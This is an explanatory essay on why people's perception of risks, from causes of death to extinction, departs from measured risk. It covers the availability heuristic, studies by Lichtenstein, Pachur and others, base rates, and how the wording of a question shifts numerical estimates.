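# Why people's sense of global risk differs from measured risk

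## Perceived risk, measured risk and how to compare them

Psychologists use the term "risk perception" for people's beliefs and feelings about danger. The field took shape in the 1970s, when researchers began comparing the public's answers about floods, homicide, nuclear power and dozens of other hazards with death statistics. People often overestimate or underestimate these risks. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked Americans to estimate how many people die of various causes, and found that they overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Similar gaps appear for national and global dangers, such as wars, epidemics and terrorism. Proposed explanations range from how memory works to what newspaper editors choose to publish.

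People can worry about a risk that has not recently harmed them without misjudging it. In the World Risk Poll, an international survey, 71% of adults said in 2025 that they worried about serious harm from droughts, heatwaves and other prolonged severe weather, while 19% said that such weather had harmed them in the past two years, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The Quiet Hazards* (2026). The difference between these figures does not measure exaggeration, because the worry question has no time limit, does not ask respondents for a probability, and counts people who are only "somewhat" worried. A farmer with a one-in-fifty chance of losing the harvest may have good reason to worry but will probably not be among the 19%.

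### Four responses to one danger

A frequency judgement is a person's estimate of how often something happens or how many people it kills. Perceived risk is how dangerous it seems, which may depend on more than its probability. Worry is repeated anxious thought about a possible future harm. Priority is how much attention, money or regulation a person thinks a danger should receive.

Meier and Song (2025) recount in *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* that many questionnaires measured risk perception by asking only about likelihood, while others asked only about concern, worry or fear. A newer scale separates exposure (how likely the hazard is to occur), susceptibility (how likely it is to hurt someone who meets it), severity, and affect (the feeling it arouses). When people also answer the question "how risky is X?", their ratings of severity and affect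 predict the answer more consistently than their ratings of exposure and susceptibility do. So a poll about how "risky" something is may mostly measure how bad people think it would be and how they feel about it.

Worry is also distinct from perceived risk. Sjöberg (1998), in *Worry and Risk Perception*, found only a weak correlation between the two, even when both questions concerned the same hazard. *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?* (2018) gives the example of a person who knows that the odds of a brain tumour are extremely low but still fears one and has a gut feeling of being vulnerable to it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Dillard, Lester and Holyfield asked 248 students and 300 other adults to describe their risk as a number, in words, in comparison with others and as a feeling. Of the four measures, the feeling of risk was most closely related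 to worry and to intentions such as getting vaccinated.

People can also give priority to risks they consider unlikely. In the Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2025*, 69% of 10,536 adults agreed that it is important to be prepared for emergencies that are unlikely to happen. Someone who calls for preparation therefore does not necessarily expect the emergency.

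Nuclear power in the United States of the late 1970s shows how far people's estimates of deaths, ratings of risk, worry and priorities for action can differ. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979), in *Rating the Risks*, asked several groups to rate 30 activities and technologies, giving a 10 to the least risky and scaling the others up from there. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, rated nuclear power the riskiest, while technical experts rated it much lower. Yet the lay groups, including strong opponents of nuclear power, agreed with the experts that reactors killed very few people in an ordinary year. The lay respondents were thinking of a disaster. Almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year was disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. Nuclear power also scored at or near the extreme on dread, the nearest thing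 to worry in this research. It was a high priority for its opponents, whose movement was by then holding up the licensing and construction of plants. A person could, without contradiction, be right about the deaths in a normal year and still rate the risk as high, dread it and want action on it.

The wording and order of questions also affect people's answers. Meier and Song gave 1,352 people the newer scale with its questions in varying orders. Ratings of overall risk shifted toward the specific ratings when those came first, and ratings of severity and affect shifted toward the probability ratings. The probability ratings did not shift. This is some reason to trust judgements of likelihood more than judgements of overall risk, but only while the answer format stays the same.

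How much people appear to overestimate a risk can depend on how the question is asked. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which one group estimated how many of every 100,000 people with influenza die. Their average answer was 393. Another group was told that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year, and estimated how many of them die. Their average answer was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000. The paper gives the actual rate as 1 per 100,000, so the first group overestimated it by a factor of nearly 400 and the second by a factor of six.

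### Where the measured number comes from

Measured risk usually starts from a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened, per year or per person, in a stated set of past cases called the reference class. For example, Slovic and colleagues note that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir first fills, though engineers at the time typically did not calculate a failure probability for a new dam. That base rate would have given the engineers of the Teton Dam in Idaho, which collapsed in 1976, a reason to doubt their certainty that they had solved the problems that came up during construction.

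It would not have settled the matter, because an engineer could fairly object that Teton belonged in a narrower class, such as dams on similar rock, where failures might be more or less common. A narrower class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer events, so its rate is less certain. No rule determines the right class, so two honest analysts can draw different base rates from the same records.

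For causes of death, the usual unit is deaths per 100,000 people per year. *Facts vs. Fears* gives American statistics for a population of 205 million, which work out to about 360 deaths per 100,000 for heart disease, 19 for diabetes, 9 for homicide and 0.05 for tornadoes. These averages include people who live far from where tornadoes occur. Other comparisons need a different denominator. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* compares power sources by deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, because fossil fuels supply so much of the world's power that one would expect them to cause the most deaths in total. The influenza figures above are deaths per 100,000 *cases*, not per 100,000 inhabitants.

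Some measured risks are counts and others are forecasts. *Rating the Risks* could use tallies of known victims for handguns and commercial aviation. It had only uncertain inference for nuclear plants, and it found no estimate for food colouring. The main source on reactors was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a government analysis that modelled how American plants might fail. It concluded that the worst credible accident, in the worst weather and near a dense population, would kill 3,300 people promptly. It put the odds against such an accident in the next year, with 100 reactors running, at about 2,000,000 to 1.

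Nobody had counted accidents of that kind, so the analysts had to judge which chains of failures could lead to disaster and how probable each link was. In 1978, official reviewers said they were "certain" that the study had understated its margins of error, but they could not say by how much. The physicist John Holdren's more basic objection was that the chance of a serious mistake in the analysis is far larger than the tiny probability it produces. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is badly wrong, and that if it is, the true yearly risk is also 1 in 1,000. That possibility alone adds a yearly risk of 1 in a million, twice the model's figure.

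Respondents who expected 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year were disagreeing with a model's estimate, which counted only prompt deaths and left out later cancers. They may well have been wrong, but no record existed to check their answers against.

The harm figures in the World Risk Poll have a different weakness because they rely on what people report about themselves, and respondents decide for themselves what counts as "serious harm". The figures also leave out fatal harm, since only survivors can answer a survey. Lloyd's Register Foundation makes this point about work, where 16% of the workforce reported harm within two years and the International Labour Organization estimates that about 3 million people die each year.

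### From one year to many

Records tend to give yearly rates, while polls ask about the next five or ten years and people think about their lifetimes. The conversion is short. If the chance of an event in one year is p, the chance of getting through that year without it is 1 − p. The chance of getting through T years is (1 − p)^T, provided that p stays the same and one year's outcome does not affect the next. The chance of at least one event in T years is therefore

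1 − (1 − p)^T

If the yearly chance p is 1%, the chance of at least one event is about 5% over 5 years, 22% over 25 years and 63% over 100 years. Adding up the yearly chances is roughly right for short periods but gives too high a figure for long ones, making the event certain within a century. A "once in a hundred years" event has a more than one-in-three chance of not happening in any particular hundred years.

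Driving shows how much the choice of period can affect people's views. Slovic and colleagues cite figures in which about one in every 3.5 million American car trips ended in a fatal accident and one in every 100,000 in a disabling injury. With trips in place of years, the same formula gives about a 1% chance of death and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury over 50 years and some 40,000 trips. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figures viewed seat belts more favourably than people who considered a single trip.

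The formula also converts a probability over many years into an annual one. If the risk is constant, a 50% chance of an event within 25 years is equivalent to about 2.7% a year, or about 13% over five years. Two people who give the 25-year and five-year figures may therefore agree about the risk.

Converting a yearly risk, p, into a risk over a century needs more care when p itself is uncertain. If an expert thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%, the average is 1%. But the chance of the event over a century is about 43%, not the 63% that a constant 1% yearly risk would give, because there is a 50% chance that the event never happens. This correction is small for dangers with a long record but can be large where the record is thin.

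### A share of people is not a probability

Suppose a poll finds that 46% of people think X is likely in the next ten years and 54% think it is unlikely. A headline writer could easily misreport this as "the public sees a 46% chance of X". The three invented publics below would all produce the same poll result.

| Public | Those who say "likely" mean | Those who say "unlikely" mean | Average probability |
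|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 30% |
| B | 51% | 49% | 50% |
| C | 90% | 40% | 63% |

The share of people who call X "likely" in a poll is the share who put its probability above their own threshold for that word, and the threshold may differ from person to person. If everyone gave X a 46% probability and used "likely" only for probabilities above 50%, the poll would report 0%. Finding out what probability the public gives X requires asking people for a number, and numerical questions have their own problems.

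The Cabinet Office found that 55% of British adults think it likely or very likely that a storm severe enough to disrupt transport or injure people will affect their local area within two years. We can't tell from this figure alone whether people overestimate the risk. If such storms were certain in the places where 55% of people live and impossible everywhere else, and everybody knew it, the survey would still return 55% and every respondent would be right. The same caution applies to polls about the chance of war.

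### Four kinds of gap

A gap in *level* is a difference between an estimate and a record of the same quantity, such as yearly deaths from one cause. A gap in *ranking* is a difference in the order of dangers, and it can exist whether the estimates are too high or too low. *Facts vs. Fears* reports that participants put homicide at about 5,600 deaths a year and diabetes at about 1,500, when the recorded figures were roughly 18,900 and 39,000. They underestimated both and got the order wrong. A person who multiplied every death toll by ten would have the levels wrong but the ranking right.

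Rankings of perceived risk need more cautious interpretation than rankings of deaths. In *Rating the Risks*, experts' ratings correlated with yearly deaths at 0.92, while lay groups' ratings correlated at between 0.50 and 0.62. The lay respondents would be plainly wrong only if they had meant "yearly deaths" by "risk", and whether they should have meant that is a separate dispute.

Perceived and measured risk can also differ on the direction of a trend. Someone may know this year's exact murder count and still believe that murders are rising when they are falling. In the British survey, 66% expected the number of emergencies and disasters to increase over the next ten years and 7% expected a decrease. The survey counted any large-scale incident with potentially significant effects as an emergency. These forecasts can be compared with past trends but not yet with the outcome. Asking people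 how worried they are is a poor substitute for asking them about trends. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, worry about harm at work and worry about harm from food each changed by no more than one percentage point between 2023 and 2025, while reported harm at work fell from 18% to 16% and reported harm from food rose to a record 14%.

People may judge their own risk differently from the world's. Most drivers believe they are better than average, and most people think they are more likely than average to live past 80. Slovic and colleagues attribute part of this to experience, since even a bad driver makes trip after trip without mishap and learns from the news that accidents happen to others. But a difference between the two judgements is not necessarily a bias. In high-income countries, 7% of workers reported harm on the job, compared with 16% of workers worldwide, so an office worker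 in one of these countries who thinks work is dangerous in general but safe in their own country is roughly right.

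## Judging frequency from remembered examples

People rarely have records at hand when they estimate how common a danger is, so they have to work from memory. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people often judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. They named this shortcut the availability heuristic.

A person comes across cases of something, such as divorce, among acquaintances or in the news, and remembers only some of them. Later, when asked how common divorce is in the town, the person tries to recall cases, or just senses how easy that would be, and takes the ease as a sign of the number. Repetition has long been known to make things easier to recall, and the person applies this rule in reverse, assuming that whatever is easy to recall has probably happened often.

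Judging frequency by how easily examples come to mind is sensible, since common events are usually easier to recall than rare ones, and people are good at sensing that ease. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's studies, students had seven seconds to estimate how many flowers, Russian novelists or members of another category they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average estimates correlated at 0.93 with the average numbers students actually named.

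But the cases a person comes across may be a skewed sample, as when newspapers report murders and leave out strokes. Even if the sample is fair, people may remember the more striking cases better. More balanced news would help with the skewed sample but not with selective memory.

To isolate the effect of memory, Tversky and Kahneman controlled which examples people heard by playing them recorded lists of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, while others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. People asked to write down the names recalled an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. Another 99 people judged whether their list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Because different people did the two tasks, the experiment could not show whether those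 who recalled the most famous names were also the ones who misjudged the list, but better recall of the famous names still seems the most likely explanation for the error.

### Ease of recall and the number recalled

The famous names came to mind more easily and in greater numbers, so people could have been judging by either the ease or the count. In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) separated these explanations by asking people to recall either 6 or 12 occasions on which they had behaved assertively, and then to rate how assertive they were. People can easily recall six examples but struggle to recall twelve. If they judge by the count, those who recalled twelve should rate themselves as more assertive.

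People who had listed twelve assertive acts rated themselves as less assertive than people who had listed six. They also rated themselves as less assertive than people who had listed twelve *unassertive* acts. Apparently, people took the difficulty of recalling examples as evidence that there were few to recall. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) describe a further experiment in which people were led to blame the difficulty on distracting music. These people relied on the number of examples instead, and rated themselves as more assertive after listing twelve than after listing six. People therefore seem to use ease of recall as evidence only when they think it is relevant to the question.

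Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018) gathered 263 studies using this design from 142 papers. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) reports an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations after correcting for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. But the effect is unreliable. People sometimes judge by the number of examples even though the experimenter chose that number, and an attempt to replicate the assertiveness experiment with 661 people failed.

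### Forty-one causes of death

Lichtenstein and colleagues used the availability heuristic to explain why people misjudge danger. They chose 41 causes of death, from smallpox, which had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, to heart disease. They left out obscure causes and those whose death tolls varied widely from year to year.

In one task, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters compared 106 pairs of causes of death, choosing which cause killed more Americans and estimating how many times more. The students chose correctly 71% of the time and the League members 77%. Most people chose correctly when one cause was at least twice as common as the other, but some pairs produced large errors. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, yet only 20% of the students chose strokes, and their average estimate was that accidents killed 25 times as many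 people as strokes. Most of the students also chose tornadoes over asthma, which killed about 20 times as many people.

In another task, 74 students estimated the yearly deaths from each cause. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told some that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the others that electrocution killed 1,000. The students tended to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones, so the researchers drew a curve through the average answers and looked at which causes lay above or below it. Botulism, tornadoes, floods, homicide, accidents and cancer were among the furthest above the curve. Asthma, tuberculosis, diabetes, stomach cancer, strokes and heart disease were below it. Lichtenstein and colleagues described the causes above the curve as sensational and most of those below it as "undramatic, quiet killers", and concluded that people overestimate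 dramatic causes of death.

"Overestimate" is relative here. The students underestimated homicide, but by less than they underestimated other causes of similar frequency.

To find out whether the news might be responsible, the researchers went through 184 days of the 1975 local paper in Eugene, Oregon. They counted the deaths it reported from each cause and measured the space it gave them. Heart disease killed about 39 times as many Americans as homicide did, but the paper reported 278 deaths by homicide and 49 from heart disease. It reported 36 deaths from tornadoes and none from diabetes, breast cancer or 17 other causes on the list. These counts correlated at 0.56 to 0.59 with how far above or below the curve a cause lay, more strongly than any other single measure the researchers tried.

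A correlation of that size leaves room for other explanations, and Lichtenstein and colleagues offered several. Students are young, so they hear of more deaths from car crashes and fewer from strokes than older people do. Asthma is common but seldom fatal, so the examples that come to mind are mostly living people. The researchers also told 30 students about the suspected sources of error and urged them not to be swayed by publicity or memorable cases, but these students did no better than a comparison group. The bias may be stubborn, the explanation they were given may have been wrong, or they may have had too little idea of how far to adjust each answer.

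### Testing the link to the news

Later writers often cited the 1978 study as proof that news coverage warps people's estimates of danger, but its conclusion came from looking at the pattern, without a statistical test of whether people misjudged dramatic and undramatic causes differently. Pachur ran that test in *The perception of dramatic risks* (2024). He also searched 816 articles for later studies that had used at least half of the 41 causes and had measured both media coverage and people's judgements. He found two, and had worked on both: a German study, *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser, 2005), and a Swiss study, *How Do People Judge Risks* (Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, 2012).

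Pachur classed 22 causes of death as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, and left out two that he could not place. He relied on how the 1978 paper and a companion article described them, which makes the test slightly circular. Heart disease, for example, counts as undramatic only because the 1978 paper listed it among the quiet killers that people underestimate. To check this grouping, Pachur asked 250 Americans to rate how dramatic each cause was on a scale from 1 to 9. Their ratings largely agreed with his two groups, and he ran every test once with the groups and once with the ratings.

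He measured distortion with relative ranks. If N causes stand in order from rarest to commonest and a cause is in position r, its relative rank is

(r − 1) / (N − 1)

which runs from 0 for the rarest to 1 for the commonest. Subtracting a cause's rank in the death records from its rank in media coverage gives the distortion in coverage. Subtracting it from the rank in people's estimates gives the distortion in judgement.

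In the Swiss study, for example, homicide was the 15th most common of the 41 causes of death, a relative rank of 0.65 on a scale from 0 (least common) to 1 (most common). The students could recall more victims from news, films and novels for only three other causes, so homicide's media rank was about 0.93, which is 0.28 above its actual rank. But their median estimate of 50 homicides a year, the same as for five other causes, gave it a rank of 0.61, close to its actual rank.

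Pachur reported his results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by how well each one predicts the data:

Bayes factor = (probability of the data if dramatic and undramatic causes differ) / (probability of the data if they do not)

A factor of 8 means the data are eight times as probable if there is a difference as if there is none. A factor of 0.137 means they are about seven times as probable if there is no difference (1 / 0.137 ≈ 7.3). On the scale Pachur used, factors between 1/3 and 3 are inconclusive, while factors from 3 to 10 are moderate evidence of a difference, 10 to 30 strong, and above 30 very strong. The reciprocals of these factors are equally strong evidence of no difference.

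A Bayes factor measures how far the data should shift the odds of a hypothesis, not the probability that the hypothesis is true. That probability also depends on the odds someone starts with. A reader who starts out thinking that a difference is three times as likely as no difference should multiply those odds by 0.137, which gives odds of 0.41 to 1 and lowers the probability of a difference from 75% to about 29%.

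| Study | People who made estimates | Bayes factor: distortion in media coverage | Bayes factor: distortion in judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1978 | 74 | 747 | 8.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | 45 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | 85 | 15,941 | 0.22 |
| All three | 204 | 2,430 | 0.137 |

The figures in the table come from comparing dramatic with undramatic causes. The German evidence about the media was weak on that comparison but very strong (62) when Pachur used the drama ratings instead. Coverage therefore favoured dramatic causes in all three countries. People's judgements favoured them only in the American study of 1978, where the evidence was moderate. Across the three studies, media coverage raised dramatic causes relative to undramatic ones by about ten places in a list of 41, and people's judgements raised them by about one.

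Pachur's data rule out fairly well a distortion in judgement as large as the one in the media, but they don't settle whether people overestimate dramatic causes of death a little. *People don't overestimate the frequency of dramatic causes of death* (2024), an announcement by his university, the Technical University of Munich, therefore overstates the result when it says he debunked the old assumption. In an appendix, Pachur added eight datasets that contained people's estimates but no measure of coverage. With all eleven datasets, the Bayes factors were 0.40 for the two groups of causes and 0.67 for the drama ratings, and both are inconclusive. When he used the ratings, the most plausible range for the effect lay just above zero, which would mean that people overestimate dramatic causes slightly.

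Ranks also hide errors in estimated death counts that leave the order of causes unchanged. Pachur preferred ranks because a few causes kill far more people than the rest, which can skew statistical tests, and he points out that ranks were sensitive enough to detect the distortion in the 1978 data. But his analysis doesn't show how many extra deaths people imagine from a dramatic cause.

### Deaths among friends and family

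If people do not take their estimates from the news, they must get them from somewhere else. Hertwig and colleagues had tested four possibilities.

People might estimate how common a cause of death is by counting the deaths they can recall among their family, friends and acquaintances. They might go by how easily the cause's name comes to mind, which should depend on how often they have read it. They might have picked up, without effort, a roughly accurate sense of how often things happen, but overestimate low frequencies and underestimate high ones. Or they might know only that diseases kill more people than accidents, and accidents more than natural hazards, and judge each cause by its category.

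The researchers turned each idea into a prediction about how many people would choose cause A over cause B as the more common one:

predicted share choosing A = A's score / (A's score + B's score)

For recall, the researchers based the scores on deaths that 40 other people listed from their own social circles. If those people had listed 30 deaths from heart disease and 10 from breast cancer, for example, the researchers would predict that about 75% of people choose heart disease. For ease, they counted phrases such as "died from breast cancer", which appeared 3,302 times in an archive of German newspapers. For the accurate sense of frequency, they moved each official figure 10% of the way toward the average. For categories, they used each category's average death toll.

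The researchers then compared the predictions with the choices of 190 students in two experiments. Some students judged the causes of death from the 1978 list, and others judged the number of new cases of various cancers or infectious diseases. The typical error was 19.8 percentage points for recall, 20.5 for the accurate sense of frequency, 26.6 for ease and 29.2 for categories. Newspaper mentions predicted the students' judgements well for cancers but very poorly for infections.

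The two leading explanations performed almost equally well, though they assume people have quite different knowledge. People's mistakes can distinguish them. In 199 of the 736 pairs, most students chose the wrong answer. A roughly accurate sense of frequency would not produce these wrong majorities, while the recall explanation correctly predicted 162 of them. But it also predicted a wrong majority in 74 pairs where most students were right. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that people switch between methods, and that someone who can recall no cases may fall back on a general impression. They also found that much of the error could be random scatter in people's answers rather than bias.

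Pachur and colleagues tested whether the deaths people recall or the dread they feel better predicts their judgments of which causes kill more people. In the first experiment, 33 Swiss students judged which of two cancers killed more people. When both recall and dread yielded a prediction, the number of deaths a student could recall from their own circle predicted 74% of choices, while their dread ratings predicted 54%, little better than chance. In the second experiment, which used the 41 causes of death from the 1978 study, recall predicted 81.5% of choices and the best measure of dread predicted 76.7%. Predictions based on recall were less accurate when they also counted deaths that students remembered from news, films and novels.

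The result was different when the students judged how much public money the government should spend to prevent one death from each cause, or which cause posed the higher "risk". Dread then predicted their answers about as well as recall did.

In his 2024 analysis, Pachur put recall from people's own circles, media coverage and the true frequencies into the same statistical model. Over the three studies, the Bayes factor for a link between people's judgements and deaths in their own circles was 119.77, which is very strong evidence. For a link with media coverage it was 0.17, which Pachur calls strong evidence against a link but which is moderate on his own scale.

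These findings are consistent with the availability heuristic, since people still seem to judge from the examples they remember. But they suggest that people rely more on deaths among people they know than on deaths in the news. That is usually wise, because deaths among friends and relatives are not selected for newsworthiness, and in all three studies they followed the official figures more closely than media coverage did.

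The reason people set the media examples aside is less clear. The Swiss students could recall an average of 14 tornado deaths from the media, yet their median estimate of yearly tornado deaths in Switzerland was zero. They may have doubted that media reports were a representative sample, as Pachur suggests, or they may have known that the tornadoes were in other countries. If they knew this, they would have had no reason to leave those examples out of an estimate of worldwide deaths.

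The evidence for the role of people's own circles also has weaknesses. The researchers did not change what people remembered, so the link may not be causal, although in the Swiss study it held up after they allowed for the true frequencies. Most participants were students, and in the Swiss experiments most were women. Recall also often fails to distinguish between two causes. In the second Swiss experiment it favoured one in only 29% of pairs, because students usually knew of equally many victims of both, often none. Their accuracy was 75% when recall favoured one cause and 61% when it did not.

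### Dangers that people know only from the media

Most people in peaceful countries know nobody who has died in a recent war, a famine or a distant earthquake, so they cannot judge from their own circles how common these events are. They have to rely on the media, dread and what they have learned about history. The Swiss students tended to rely on dread when they could not judge from their own circles, but they were comparing familiar causes of death in their own country.

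None of the three studies can settle whether the news affects people's estimates of war deaths. Two of them took their causes of death from the 1978 list, which was designed to exclude causes that fluctuate widely from year to year, and few causes fluctuate more than war. People's judgements about diabetes and homicide are therefore not good evidence that the news has no effect on their estimates of war deaths, nor is the 1978 study good evidence that it does.

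The studies did not measure worry either. Pachur says his results leave open whether the media affect people's concern about a danger or their sense of how risky it is. The older research he cites is mixed. One comparison found that Americans and Hungarians differed in their perceptions of risk in ways that matched differences in news coverage, but a study that followed people over time found no link between changes in coverage and changes in perceived risk.

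## Why rare dangers are overestimated when people give numbers

People overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones, even for causes that hardly anyone fears or reads about. As a result, the curve that Lichtenstein and colleagues drew through people's estimates rises too slowly as actual deaths increase. The dispute over dramatic causes of death is about which causes lie above or below that curve, and those deviations are smaller than this overall error.

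### The flattened scale of 1978

Students who were told that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year estimated, on average, that vitamin poisoning killed 237, when the recorded figure was about 1. They estimated 379 deaths from botulism, which killed about 2 people, and 25,900 from heart disease, which killed about 738,000. All diseases together killed about 1.7 million times as many people as vitamin poisoning, but the students' estimates for the two differed by a factor of only 340. The students generally overestimated deaths from causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated deaths from causes that killed more.

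News coverage probably doesn't explain why people overestimate the rarest causes of death. In the issues the researchers checked, the Eugene newspaper reported no deaths from the nine rarest causes on the list, yet the students overestimated all nine. Fear probably doesn't explain it either, since the nine included measles, whooping cough and fireworks.

Lichtenstein and colleagues also asked people to compare how common various occupations and English words were. People slightly understated the differences in frequency between occupations, but not between words, so they were willing to give very large ratios when they knew the material. The researchers suggested that exposure might explain the difference, because people meet thousands of words a day, fewer examples of each occupation, and very few deaths.

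One proposed explanation for the flattening is anchoring, in which people start from some number and adjust it too little. Students told that electrocution killed 1,000 people gave lower estimates for most causes than students told that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000. The electrocution group tended to overestimate causes with fewer than about 250 deaths and underestimate those with more. The other proposed explanation is that people recall about as many examples from a small category as from a large one. If they judge by the number they recall, their estimates will be too similar.

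### A compromise with a prior guess

Flattening can also result from sensible caution. Suppose someone sees three very tall trees of an unfamiliar species. The species is probably taller than most, but these three may be unusually tall, so a good guess at its average height lies between their height and that of trees in general. *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception* (Landy, Guay and Marghetis, 2017) uses this example to explain why people might move an uncertain estimate toward a prior guess, the value they would expect before considering the particular case.

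Their model works with odds. If a proportion is p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and its log-odds are the logarithm of that number. On this scale, the step from 6% to 20% is about as large as the step from 20% to 50%, which seems to match how people think about proportions. The model is

log-odds of the estimate = w × log-odds of the true value + (1 − w) × log-odds of the prior guess

The weight w, between 0 and 1, measures how much people rely on their information about the particular case. The model assumes that this information is correct, so any error comes from relying on it only partly.

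Take w = 0.7, a prior guess of 10% and a true value of 0.1%. The log-odds of 0.1% are −6.91 and those of 10% are −2.20, so the log-odds of the estimate are

0.7 × (−6.91) + 0.3 × (−2.20) = −5.49

which converts back to about 0.4%. The same calculation gives the other estimates in this table.

| True value | Estimate | Estimate divided by true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.016% | 16 |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 4 |
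| 1% | 2% | 2 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 30% | 22% | 0.7 |
| 90% | 71% | 0.8 |

For small values, the exaggeration roughly doubles each time the true value falls tenfold. A perfectly informed person who answered this way would seem badly misinformed about anything rare. But answering this way can reduce a person's average error over many questions when their information is unreliable.

### From population shares to deaths

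Landy and colleagues tested the model on estimates of population shares, such as the percentage of a country's people who are immigrants, Muslim or over 65. In 2014, the polling company Ipsos asked 11,527 people in 14 countries for such estimates. In 95 of 98 cases, the average answer was too high for a small group or too low for a large one. The answers typically differed from the true shares by 17 percentage points, but from the model's predictions by only 6. In a European survey, 38,339 people estimated the share of foreign-born residents, and their answers typically differed from the true shares by 9 points and from the model's predictions by 5.

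Some of that improvement was inevitable, because the researchers chose the weight and prior guess that best fitted the same answers. But the model also changes how to interpret the remaining errors. People in all 14 countries overestimated the number of immigrants, in some cases by a factor of eight, but most of these estimates were lower than the model predicts for groups of that size. If the model is right, something about immigration pushed people's estimates down, whereas commentators often blame such overestimates on xenophobia or media coverage.

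*Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) makes the same case about Americans' estimates of the country's Black, Latino, Muslim, Asian and Jewish populations.

The model may well apply to danger too, since researchers had already used the same equation to describe how people judge probabilities and risks. But the surveys asked for the number of people "out of every 100", which leaves little room for answers below 1%. Botulism killed about one American in 100 million each year. People's prior guess about danger is also hard to know. The 1978 curve crossed the true figures at 800 deaths a year, or about 4 per million Americans, far below the 10% in the example above. If researchers can only work out the prior guess from people's answers, they can use the model to describe an overestimate but not to predict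 its size.

Another Ipsos survey, *Why do you think fewer people die from disease*, shows both flattening and another pattern. It reports the average guesses of 16,000 people in 32 countries about the share of deaths due to various causes.

| Cause | Average guess | Recorded share worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 11% | 32% |
| Cancer | 15% | 24% |
| Neurological disorders | 5% | 9% |
| Transport injuries | 10% | 2% |
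| Violence and substance abuse | 8% | 1% |

People's guesses are much closer together than the recorded shares of deaths. The survey covered 14 causes, so a person who knew nothing about any of them might have given each one about 7%. Combining that starting guess with some knowledge of each cause would raise the estimates for rare causes, but it can't change the order of the causes, and people put transport injuries well above neurological disorders, which kill more than four times as many people.

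Experts whom Ipsos consulted pointed to the availability heuristic and news coverage as explanations. Theo Vos, of the institute that supplied the recorded figures, noted that people overestimated causes that tend to kill the young and underestimated those that tend to kill the old. Road accidents are dramatic and newsworthy, and they often kill young people, so the averages can't show which of these factors matters most.

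### Four ways to ask how deadly a disease is

The question about influenza deaths that Slovic and colleagues described came from a larger experiment in which 158 people judged how deadly 20 conditions were, from dental problems to cancer. Each person answered in one of four formats, and the researchers converted the answers into deaths per 100,000 people affected. The recorded rate for diabetes was 800 per 100,000.

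| What people estimated | Average estimate for diabetes, per 100,000 | Typical estimate divided by recorded rate, all 20 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100,000 people affected | 487 | 1.9 |
| Number who died, given the number affected | 101 | 1.1 |
| Number who survived for each person who died | 52 | 0.2 |
| Number who survived, given the number who died | 5,666 | 3.5 |

The highest estimate for diabetes is 109 times the lowest. A researcher who used only the last format would conclude that people overestimate how deadly diseases are, and one who used only the third would conclude the opposite. Both formats asked about survivors, so the difference can't be due simply to whether the question drew attention to death or survival. A second experiment, with different participants and ten of the conditions, produced much the same pattern, which the researchers could not satisfactorily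 explain.

The order of the conditions was much more stable across formats, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.83 (1 would mean an identical order). People apparently had a fair idea of which conditions were deadlier, but not of the rates themselves.

### Extinction at 1 in 20 or 1 in 15 million

The format made a far larger difference in a survey about human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its tournament on threats to humanity. The graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, this was close to the tournament's medians of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

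The institute then asked people from the same sample again, but first showed them examples of known probabilities and had them fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning during their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median estimate of the chance of extinction was now 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than 5%. For extinction caused by artificial intelligence, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

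The shrinkage model can't easily account for a difference of this size. With the weight and prior guess used above, a person who believed the chance was 1 in 15 million would answer about 1 in 200,000. For the answer to be 5%, the weight would have to fall from 0.7 to about 0.05, which would mean people almost entirely ignored what they believed about extinction.

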